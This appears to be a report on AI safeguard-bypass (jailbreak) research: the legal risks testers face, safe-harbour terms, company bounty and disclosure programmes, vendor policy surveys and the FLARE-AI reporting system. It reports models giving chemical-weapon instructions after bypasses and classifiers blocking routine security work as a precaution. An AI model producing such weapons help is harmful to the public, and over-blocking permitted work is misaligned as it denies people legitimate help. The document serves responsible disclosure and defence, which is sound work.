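The title of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the outcome about right. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201, the researcher can now cite the Register's analysis. But the Register only interpreted the law, and a court could read it differently. Her analysis also covers only generative AI offered as an online service, so it offers little guidance on models that people download and run themselves. Breaking encryption or copy protection for AI research other than security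 research probably remains unlawful.

The Librarian agreed with the Register that the subject deserved attention from Congress and regulators, and called section 1201 ill-suited to basic policy questions about new technologies. The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced on October 28, 2026 that it had grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with first comments due on December 7. The only subject its overview mentions is repair, so it is unclear from the overview whether any class covers AI research. The 2024 decision stands for now, since renewed exemptions will run from October 2027.

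### Computer-misuse law and material that is illegal to possess

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Copyright Office's decision did not change this law. Someone who types requests into a chatbot they have paid for is very unlike a typical hacker, but someone whose test of an AI agent reaches other people's files or accounts is much more like one.

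The Justice Department's charging policy for the CFAA protects good-faith security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that much AI testing may not qualify, because a test for discrimination, sexual imagery or inaccurate answers isn't necessarily about security. The same bypass method can get a model to write attack code, which sounds like a security matter, and to produce racist abuse, which may not. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the CFAA also leave different gaps, so a researcher can be protected under one law and still be exposed under the other.

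People who pass a finding on face the same problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave organisations broad legal protection for sharing information for cybersecurity purposes, but a report about harmful content might not qualify. After the copyright decision, the Center noted that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets write that HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programmes for other organisations, has urged the department to extend its protection of security research to AI research. Even a generous charging policy would guide only federal prosecutors. It wouldn't stop a company from suing, and it would have no force in other countries.

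The child-safety experts' warning about reports also applies to tests, because some material, mainly sexual images of children, is illegal to possess for any purpose. Lawyers call this strict liability. A tester who gets past an image generator's safeguards can commit an offence through the test itself, because it leaves an illegal file on their computer.

A researcher can reduce this risk by stopping before the model produces the output, but the report then contains no direct evidence that the safeguard fails. A developer's promise cannot solve the problem, because the developer cannot make possession legal. Only a change in the law, or testing by people legally authorised to handle the material, could solve it.

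### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from some of these consequences. Developers can create one without waiting for legislation by making a public promise in their own terms. The promise has to settle several issues, and a badly drafted clause on any of them can leave the tester exposed.

| Clause | What it has to settle | How it can fail |
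|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone who tests in good faith, or only people the company has admitted | Students and hobbyists without an institution may be left out |
| Which conduct | Acts the terms otherwise forbid, such as seeking prohibited answers or sending automated requests | A clause written for software bugs may not extend to bypasses |
| Which duties | Rules of engagement, such as leaving other users' data alone and reporting through a set channel | Vague rules let the company decide afterwards that the tester broke them |
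| What the company promises | To take no legal action, and perhaps to leave the account open | A promise not to sue doesn't prevent a ban |
| Whom it binds | The company that makes it | Prosecutors and other companies can still act |

A 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, announced by Stanford CRFM, supplies legal language for developers to adopt. It notes that ordinary terms of service often ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can deter testers when a company reads the terms broadly. For example, sending a model the same request a thousand times to measure how often it fails could count as automatic data collection.

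Under the proposal, a developer publishes rules of engagement and commits not to take legal action if there is no evidence that a researcher broke them. This wording favours the researcher, who doesn't have to prove good faith first, because the developer has to find a breach. The proposal also asks companies to accept anonymous reports and keep talking to the reporter while they reproduce and fix the flaw. Anonymity helps people who fear retaliation, but it makes the safe harbour harder to apply, since a company can't easily check whether an unknown person followed its rules.

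As worded, the announcement's central promise concerns legal action, but the documented harm to researchers is mostly lost accounts. A developer could keep the promise and still ban every tester it noticed. An effective safe harbour for bypasses would have to protect accounts too, perhaps by letting testers register in advance or giving them a quick appeal. A company could fairly object to a blanket rule protecting accounts, because a criminal caught seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher.

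The exact wording of the promise also matters under the CFAA, because liability depends on authorisation. If a company declares that research within its rules *is authorised*, the conduct may not meet the definition of the offence, and the declaration could help the researcher even against a prosecutor. If the company only promises not to sue, the access may still be unauthorised. Cohen and Sherrets describe the disclosure programmes that HackerOne supports as secure, authorised channels. A platform such as HackerOne can recommend protective terms, but only the company that owns a product can authorise anyone to test it.

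A company's safe harbour gives researchers no protection against other companies, which is awkward when a bypass also works on those companies' products. A researcher who finds a bypass on a product with a good safe harbour and then tries it on four competitors' products needs permission from all four, even though checking those products is the responsible thing to do if they may be vulnerable too.

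### What developers currently offer

Few developers' terms clearly protect researchers who study safeguard bypasses. Companies usually attach their promises of protection to a disclosure policy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. A researcher who reports an excluded finding can't be sure the promise applies. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for biological and other weapons-related bypasses, but participants have to be accepted and sign an NDA that restricts what they can reveal.

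Anthropic's programme for bypasses of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards lets anyone submit a finding without an NDA and explicitly allows researchers to report the same bypass to other affected companies. This removes one legal worry, that telling a competitor would breach an agreement with Anthropic. The permission doesn't cover bypasses in biology or chemistry, where the harm could be greater.

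OpenAI has taken a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who defend computer systems access to more capable or less restricted models. OpenAI writes in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and researchers who need still more permissive models can express interest in an invitation-only programme. According to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026), OpenAI's Daybreak programme for partners has two tiers, and the higher one comes with a more advanced cybersecurity model.

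Such schemes spare legitimate researchers many refusals, but they aren't safe harbours. OpenAI states that users with trusted access must still obey its usage policies and terms of use. A verified researcher who probes for forbidden answers may be breaking the same rules as an unverified user, and presumably has more to lose, because the special access depends on OpenAI's continued approval. Identity checks also make it harder to report anonymously. But OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep control, since a model that refuses fewer hacking requests is dangerous if a vetted person's account is stolen or misused.

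Legal threats can also backfire on the company that makes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, and treat the case as a warning of what happens when companies make excessive threats or break good-faith commitments. Publishing anonymously can seem safer to a researcher who expects to be sued for reporting privately, but attackers then learn of the flaw at the same time as the developer.

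### Whether a report creates liability for the developer

Developers also have legal worries. To win a negligence case, someone harmed by a model's output generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If an attacker used a bypass that had already been reported, the dated report would help the plaintiff because it shows that the developer knew about the danger and had time to act. In 2024, legal scholars warned that fear of lawsuits could keep developers from documenting their models' risks, since such records might help plaintiffs establish negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this warning and infer that developers have a perverse incentive not to acknowledge reports of bypasses.

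They offer two pieces of evidence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal bypass, using the address the company gives for model problems. He included screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then retreated from that position after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

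The testimony shows that at least one developer takes liability seriously, but not that any developer ignores reports because of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that an understaffed safety team or a badly managed inbox could equally explain one unanswered email. The scholars' warning also concerns records that a company creates itself, whereas an outsider's report already exists, and the sender keeps a copy whether or not the company replies. A court might think worse of a developer that received a warning about chemical weapons and did nothing than of one that investigated and fixed the problem.

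Other developers' behaviour also counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find bypasses, and OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's expectation that more would be found in GPT-5.6. Companies that feared every written record would do neither. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetable for fixes. Legal caution could explain some of that, since a report marked "minor" does less damage in court than one marked "critical", but so could concern for reputation or an honest difference of opinion.

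Outside pressure can make a developer more open. An alleged bypass of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards led the US government to shut down access to the model within days of its launch, and Anthropic afterwards created the disclosure programme described above. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's openness to that pressure, and expect legal and regulatory pressure to give other developers more reason to cooperate with FLARE-AI. This seems to conflict with their argument that fear of liability makes companies ignore reports, but both can be true. A developer benefits from not knowing about a flaw if it expects the flaw to stay hidden, but if it expects the flaw to become public, it is better off being able to show that it acted promptly.

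Researchers have a practical reason to send reports through a third party. FLARE-AI passes submissions to CERT/CC, which leaves a record outside the developer's control and makes it much harder for the developer to claim later that it never received the warning.

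## Where a bypass can be reported

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all run bounty programmes for flaws in their products, but their public programmes generally exclude safeguard bypasses. Someone who finds a bypass therefore needs a separate channel, which may be a restricted bounty, an email address or a feedback button. The table lists the main options at these companies in 2026.

| Channel | Bypasses covered | Who may report | Payment |
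|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal ones in biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000, or less for partial success |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None, apart from case-by-case exceptions | Anyone | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, detailed ones in biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cybersecurity bypasses of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None |
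| Anthropic, email | Any | Anyone | None stated |
| Google, feedback inside the product | Individual harmful answers | Any user | None |
| xAI, email | Any "model issues" | Anyone | None stated |

### OpenAI

OpenAI pays for bypasses mainly in biology, and until recently it did so through short contests. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack ChatGPT Agent. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) opened, accepting applications for three weeks. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its latest contest, on GPT-5.5, into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal bypass to $50,000. Researchers can apply at any time by giving their name, affiliation and experience. The programme covered GPT-5.6 immediately, and OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 after July 27.

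OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full reward only for a single prompt that got answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions, starting from a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation. The GPT-5 contest had ten questions and also offered $10,000 to the first team to get them all answered using several prompts. OpenAI can pay smaller sums for partial success, but someone who finds a narrow bypass can't tell in advance whether it will earn anything.

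OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. A hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify. If OpenAI applied that rule to bypasses, it would exclude a method that works on 5% of attempts, even though an attacker could keep trying until it worked.

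Bypasses are normally outside this programme's scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix with a specific, practical step. The second condition favours bypasses that are easy to fix over those that are hard to fix, which OpenAI arguably has more need to hear about. OpenAI also rules out trivial cases, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat something that is easy to find with a search engine.

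These rules leave a gap for cybersecurity bypasses. The UK AI Security Institute repeatedly found universal bypasses of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, but a similar finding from an outsider would not qualify for the biology bounty. The outsider would have to hope for an exception under the Safety Bug Bounty or wait for one of OpenAI's occasional private campaigns on particular harms. Neither bounty's announcement commits OpenAI to a deadline for replying.

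Some potential testers dislike the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were mostly critical of the GPT-5.5 contest. Commenters complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and that people outside the contest had no responsible way to report a bypass. One commenter who worked on related subjects called the NDA "a lot to ask", but forum comments can't show how many qualified people stay away.

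### Anthropic

Anthropic handles biology and cybersecurity bypasses very differently, and its biology bounty resembles OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants sign an NDA, receive a set of harmful biological questions and look for a method that gets detailed answers to a wide range of them. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal bypass, compared with a maximum of $15,000 in an earlier bounty.

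Participants also get free access, for authorised testing only, to a version of the latest model with its live classifiers. That should remove much of the worry about losing an account partway through a project. The programme runs all year, as OpenAI's now does, so both companies have partly met Barton-Cooper and Gleave's demand for permanent channels instead of one- or two-month windows.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both companies mentioned chemistry in earlier bounties, but their current descriptions specify only biology, so someone with a bypass for chemical weapons may want to ask before applying.

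Anthropic has a disclosure programme for cybersecurity that covers only one model, Claude Fable 5. On July 1, 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the company planned to launch it on HackerOne after the dispute with the US government over an alleged bypass. Researchers don't have to apply or sign an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay them.

When Anthropic announced the launch, it also published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. They should stop all help with writing malware, extorting victims with ransomware or sabotaging power and water systems. They should also block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking. The classifiers are supposed to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, but in practice they block many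 of these requests as a precaution.

The list makes it much easier for a finder to tell whether a result is a failure. Fable 5's safeguards have failed if it writes working ransomware, but probably not if it finds a simple vulnerability that many other models also find. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, because Anthropic publishes those prompts. The bounty's terms include no comparable public list for biology, and finders in that field see the test questions only after signing the NDA.

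Government pressure probably explains much of the difference between the two programmes, but Anthropic also has a reason to be more careful with biology. A list of the most dangerous biological questions could help an attacker, whereas most activities on the cyber list are familiar to anyone in the field. That risk justifies restricting who sees the questions, but it doesn't explain why a stranger shouldn't be able to submit a biological bypass on the same terms as a cyber one.

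The cyber programme's lack of payment could also matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a bypass on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. By that reasoning, the programme should appeal to people who want to help or get credit, but not much to those who want money.

Someone who finds a bypass but belongs to neither programme can still email the company. In the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, Anthropic excludes bypasses but asks people to send them to a "modelbugbounty" address, with enough detail to replicate the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty has nowhere to safely disclose a weapons-related bypass directly to developers. This is too strong in Anthropic's case if they mean that no address exists, but their concern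 about safety is reasonable because the published terms include little about what happens to such an email.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions to the public bounty within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its rules. It doesn't make clear whether either promise covers a bypass sent by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address, "usersafety", for the same kind of report. In it, Anthropic also asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it separately to each company. Anthropic has closed an older disclosure programme and now sends its users to the public bounty.

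### Google

Google has excluded bypasses from its rewards since at least October 2023. Under that year's rules, Google (2023) agreed to pay for reports of hidden instructions that change a victim's account, but not for reports of getting a product to generate forbidden or false content in one's own session. It kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. By then Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws.

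Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives several reasons for excluding bypasses. A bypass usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, so Google finds it hard to assess the impact on users. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it can't easily tell when two bypasses are the same. The number of possible bypasses may also be infinite.

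The first reason makes sense for a rude or inaccurate answer, which harms at most the person who asked for it, but much less sense for help with weapons, where the potential victims were never part of the conversation. The second applies only to paying for bypasses, since an unpaid programme doesn't have to decide who reported one first. The third is harder to answer, because a company that accepted every bypass could receive more reports than it can handle. OpenAI and Anthropic limit the problem by paying only for universal bypasses in one dangerous field, and Google could do the same.

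Google wants users to report harmful content through the feedback feature in each product. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* argues that this captures information its safety teams need, such as the user's context and the model version. Google has also said that a bounty isn't the right solution because fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that last claim, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's work with the government institutes offers some support, because one reported bypass led the company to redesign its safeguards against a whole class of weakness. But the UK institute kept finding new bypasses after OpenAI fixed the earlier ones, so Google is probably right that the general problem will take a long time to solve. The wait for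 a general solution isn't a good reason to refuse detailed reports in the meantime.

They also tried the feedback features. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but receives no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. On a second form, for legal complaints, the user is asked to explain why the content is unlawful in their country and is warned that Google may take no action. Neither form has a place to describe the method used to get the answers, so someone with a universal bypass could flag dozens of dangerous answers without telling Google that the same method produced them all.

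Google's point about context and version is a good one, though, and it could collect both in a form designed for bypasses.

### Meta and xAI

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta and xAI, like Google, focus any disclosure programmes they run on conventional security problems, such as stealing company data, getting into other people's accounts or defeating a login. Under xAI's bounty rules, people should email model issues to a safety address instead.

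Barton-Cooper emailed his October 2025 report to that address and, by his own account, got only an automated reply. His account doesn't show whether anyone at xAI read the email, and the company could have fixed the bypass without telling him. But a finder in his position has no way of knowing, and may reasonably conclude that publishing is the only way to get attention.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose expert panels grade AI companies on safety, looked at disclosure and bounties in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. Google got the same grade as two companies that pay for bypasses, so the grade evidently depends on much more than how a company handles reports.

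### The policies of 264 vendors

Most companies that sell AI products are much smaller than these five, and many have no reporting channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, compiled a sample of 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on the main bounty platforms, in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, through search engines and on the company's own site.

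No reporting channel was found at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bounty programmes, 16% ran unpaid disclosure programmes, and the rest offered just an email address or something similar. Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly mentioned AI-related weaknesses.

Piao and colleagues then coded the AI-related passages in those 48 companies' policies. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Companies were most willing to accept weaknesses that resemble ordinary security flaws. Copying a model by querying it was in scope in 90% of cases, and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks the model, was in scope in 71%. Harmful outputs were in scope in 45% of cases and jailbreaks in 27%.

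Even 27% is too high an estimate of the share of companies that accept bypasses, because it excludes companies that never mention AI weaknesses. If all 48 companies had taken a position on jailbreaks, 27% would be about 13 companies, or 5% of the full sample.

Companies that supply AI models did better than the rest. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% either mentioned AI vulnerabilities or included AI products in their scope. By contrast, 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms had no channel, though outsiders often can't reach those products as easily as a public chatbot. The sample gives a small vendor the same weight as a company with hundreds of millions of users, so for someone with a bypass of a widely used model, the policies of a few large developers matter far more than the average.

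Companies whose policies mention AI also tend to offer researchers better terms. About 67% of their policies had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the policies that never mentioned AI. These companies were also about twice as likely to describe how they would respond to reports, although some did so to warn that they would handle AI reports more slowly than others.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They linked 320 events to companies that mentioned AI in their policies, and found that most incidents involved content safety, which many of the policies exclude. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists and users, who submit many of the incidents, notice an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model. Still, content failures are common enough that companies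 have reason to want reports of them.

The study predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme, so a new count might be slightly better. Neither programme would affect the 96 companies with no channel.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

People who find a bypass can also report it to organisations that don't develop models. That may be their only option when the developer has no reporting channel, or when nobody is responsible for an open-weight model that others have modified. In their work on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems, four run by developers and eight by coordinators, incident databases and other bodies.

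| System | Systems one can report | Anonymous reports | Total fields | Shares or coordinates with others | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Its own | Yes | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Its own | No | 10–12 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, content report | Its own | No | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Its own | No | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | Yes | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
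| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | No | 28–45 | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | 53 | Yes | No |
| AVID, a vulnerability database | Any | No | 13–19 | No | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty programme | Any | No | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | 19 | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, an incident database | Any | No | 10 | No | Yes |
| OECD | Any | No | 29 | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which is awkward for a researcher who fears losing an account. Eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure. These totals overstate the options for reporting bypasses, because three of the four developer systems are mainly for security vulnerabilities, and at least Google and Anthropic turn most bypasses away from such programmes. A recipient with a policy of coordinating with others may also not pass on every report.

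The length of the forms reflects conflicting needs. In consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations in summer 2025, people who report flaws wanted a quick, simple form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to decide what was urgent. Developers said they needed to know which model and version the tester had used, how the tester reached it and where the tester was, because one model may run inside many products and under different countries' laws. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Feedback inside the product can record some of these details automatically, which supports Google's argument for it.

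But a longer form isn't necessarily better. The MITRE ATLAS form has 53 fields, and someone whose bypass works on five companies' models might have to fill in several such forms with different questions. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed, or couldn't tell which one applied to their finding. They knew even less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, much as Anthropic does.

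Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on handling child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues had an incentive to find faults because they were designing their own system, but anyone can check most of these features by opening the forms.

### British advice on starting a programme

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute published advice for companies on handling the bypass reports they receive. The advice appeared in UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which explores how far cybersecurity methods can help with bypasses. They proposed two kinds of programme, a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme and a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they drew on the NCSC's existing guide to vulnerability disclosure and on the institute's experience of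 testing safeguards and judging a public red-teaming contest.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three recommendations for developers. They should define the scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. They should review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. They should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools for copying and sharing it.

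By these standards, Anthropic's cyber programme does well on scope because the company has published what its classifiers should block. OpenAI's biology contests also had a clear, though narrow, target. Google's feedback feature does poorly on tracking because the user gets no acknowledgement. An email address such as xAI's could work if someone read the messages and numbered each one, but the sender couldn't tell whether this was happening until they got a reply.

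The two agencies also warned companies against opening a reporting channel too early. Sorting and managing reports can be a lot of work, and a developer without mature security and disclosure processes may mishandle the bypasses it receives. This could leave the public worse off than if the company had waited. A finder who trusts the new channel may keep quiet for months while their report sits unread, and the unread reports become valuable to anyone who steals them.

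The warning partly supports companies that have moved slowly. A small firm with two security engineers probably shouldn't offer $50,000 for universal bypasses and then try to read a thousand submissions, but it could still publish one address and say how long a reply may take. The argument is much weaker for Google or Meta, which have run security programmes for years and could afford to hire more reviewers.

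The NCSC and the institute supported the new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because the programmes could encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers practice. They cautioned that a programme doesn't make a model safer by itself. They also left several questions open, including what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, and how companies could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another.

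## One finding, several developers: how a report is written and shared

Most reporting channels belong to a single company, so someone whose bypass works on several companies' models has to report it to each one or find an organisation that will pass it on. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), who led the work on FLARE-AI, write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible researcher might want to contact a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

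Suppose a researcher finds a method that gets developer A's chatbot to help with writing malware, which A forbids. She then makes 50 attempts on each of five developers' systems, with these invented results:

| Developer | What she tested | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chatbot on A's website | 41 |
| B | Model reached through B's developer interface | 22 |
| C | Open-weight model on her own computer | 6 |
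| D | Chatbot on D's website | 0 |
| E | Chatbot on E's website | 0 |

The method works on three of the five systems, at very different rates. Developers A, B and C each need to reproduce the problem on their own systems, and one developer's response can put the others' users at risk.

### What a usable report contains

Longpre and colleagues list nearly 30 kinds of information that reporting forms may collect, from the reporter's name to the industry affected. A few of these matter most in a report of a bypass.

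| Field | In the invented case | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Each model's exact name, version and mode, with test dates | Another version may behave differently |
| Access path | A's website, B's developer interface, C's downloaded model | Each path can have different safeguards |
| Conditions | Settings, type of account, country | They can change the result or the law that applies |
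| Success rate | 41, 22 and 6 out of 50, and how she judged success | It tells staff how many attempts to make |
| Evidence | Steps to reproduce, redacted answers, session identifiers | Staff can confirm the failure |
| Other systems | B and C affected, D and E tested without success | Someone has to warn the other developers |
| Disclosure status | Not public, with her plans for publishing | A method that is already public is more urgent |

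A model's name alone is not enough to identify the system that failed. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its developer interface or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. If A knows only that "the model" failed, it might strengthen the filter on its website and leave its business customers exposed.

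The success rate matters because a bypass that works only some of the time is easy to miss. At C's 12% rate, an engineer who tries the method ten times has a 28% chance of never seeing it work.

D's and E's systems may also be vulnerable, even though the method never worked on them in her test. A method that works 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row, so her test can't rule out a success rate of that size. She has good reason to tell D and E as well, and to make clear that she has not seen the method work on their systems.

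Session identifiers let A's staff find the conversation in A's own logs, so the researcher doesn't have to email them working malware. C has no record of what she did on her own computer, so she would have to describe her set-up in more detail and agree with C on a secure way to send the rest of the evidence.

Reporters can also include too much guesswork. Academics who reviewed FLARE-AI doubted that an outsider could tell whether a failure came from the training data, user feedback or hidden instructions, especially in a closed system. It is better to write "unknown" than to guess confidently, because a wrong guess can send engineers to the wrong part of the system.

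### Filing the report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI has eight steps. In the first, the researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. She answers no, yes and no, which should make this a vulnerability report, one of four report types. If she had answered yes to the third, the system would have blocked the submission and directed her to the appropriate authorities.

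In the second step she selects the affected systems and can choose to give her contact details. Some of the academics were unsure whether someone reporting a flaw that affects several models should select every model or just indicate how widespread the flaw is. She should select the models of A, B and C individually, because FLARE-AI uses these tags to suggest recipients.

She then enters the harm the flaw could do, a description, evidence and her plans for disclosure. She rates severity separately for individuals and for society, since a problem that looks minor in one conversation can be serious across millions. FLARE-AI also shows her the usage policies of the products she selected, so she can identify the rule the model broke.

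The form requires only six of up to 30 fields. That keeps it short for ordinary users, but a hurried reporter could submit a valid report without the steps to reproduce the flaw, the statistical results or the disclosure status, which are among the most important fields for a bypass.

In the eighth step she downloads the report as a file that other organisations' software can read, and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects developers, coordinators and databases that match her answers. If she tagged only the affected systems, D and E won't be among the suggested developers and she has to add them herself. The suggestions may also include public incident databases. FLARE-AI is designed to give databases only public information and reserve the full technical details for developers, but she should still check what each recipient will get, because a premature public entry could end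 the embargo.

The paper on FLARE-AI describes a system that can send one report to dozens of recipients. The demo that Zhu and colleagues released on July 1, 2026 produced the file and a list of recipients, but it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. At that stage the researcher would probably still have had to contact several of the developers herself, although she could have sent them all the same file.

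### The consultation and the first months of use

The 49 experts consulted in summer 2025 included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, six from incident databases and four from coordination bodies such as CERT/CC. The developers were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese companies were not included, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the organisations were North American or European. This is a limitation for a tool meant to reach every affected developer.

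Security researchers tested early prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had found. Their complaints led to changes such as "unknown" options and a description box for each uploaded file. They also warned that many people might report the same flaw in slightly different words, and suggested software that would detect reports with similar meanings. After the consultation, the label "policy violations", which seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong, became "potential policy violations".

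These sessions show that experts could use the form and improve it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The team does not appear to have published usage figures since the release.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for managing vulnerability cases. CERT/CC experts review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on their models. McIlvenny says the experts can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. This process should work for flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, but a chatbot that merely gives a forbidden answer still fits the CVE definition poorly.

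In Knight (2026), *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence calls FLARE-AI potentially useful, but says that someone must handle a flood of reports, many of them minor, and that a credible, authoritative organisation must back the system. The connection to CERT/CC partly provides that backing, but it could also leave CERT/CC with more reports to handle.

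### Coordinating several fixes

If the researcher tells only A, the users of B's and C's models remain at risk for as long as A keeps the finding to itself. If she tells all three on the same day, they can begin work together, but they won't finish together. In the invented case, their progress might look like this:

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the bypass | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
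| Has a fix ready | Day 2 | Day 20 | Day 30 |
| Deploys the fix | Day 2 | Day 21 | Day 30 for new downloads, never for many old copies |

Developer A can update a filter quickly, while developer B has to retrain one. If A publishes an account of its fix on day 3, including how the bypass worked, anyone can try the bypass on B's model for the next 18 days, which endangers B's users.

A silent fix is much safer. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the hole. They can't do this with a filter that runs on A's servers. People already using the method will notice that it has stopped working, but this doesn't reveal the method to anyone new. C's fix could give away more if C publishes the new filter along with its model, because anyone could then examine what the filter blocks.

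A coordinator can therefore let each developer deploy its fix as soon as it is ready, but ask all of them to hold their announcements until a common date. B may want a later date than A, so the coordinator needs a deadline to keep a slow developer from postponing publication forever. How long the embargo should last is disputed.

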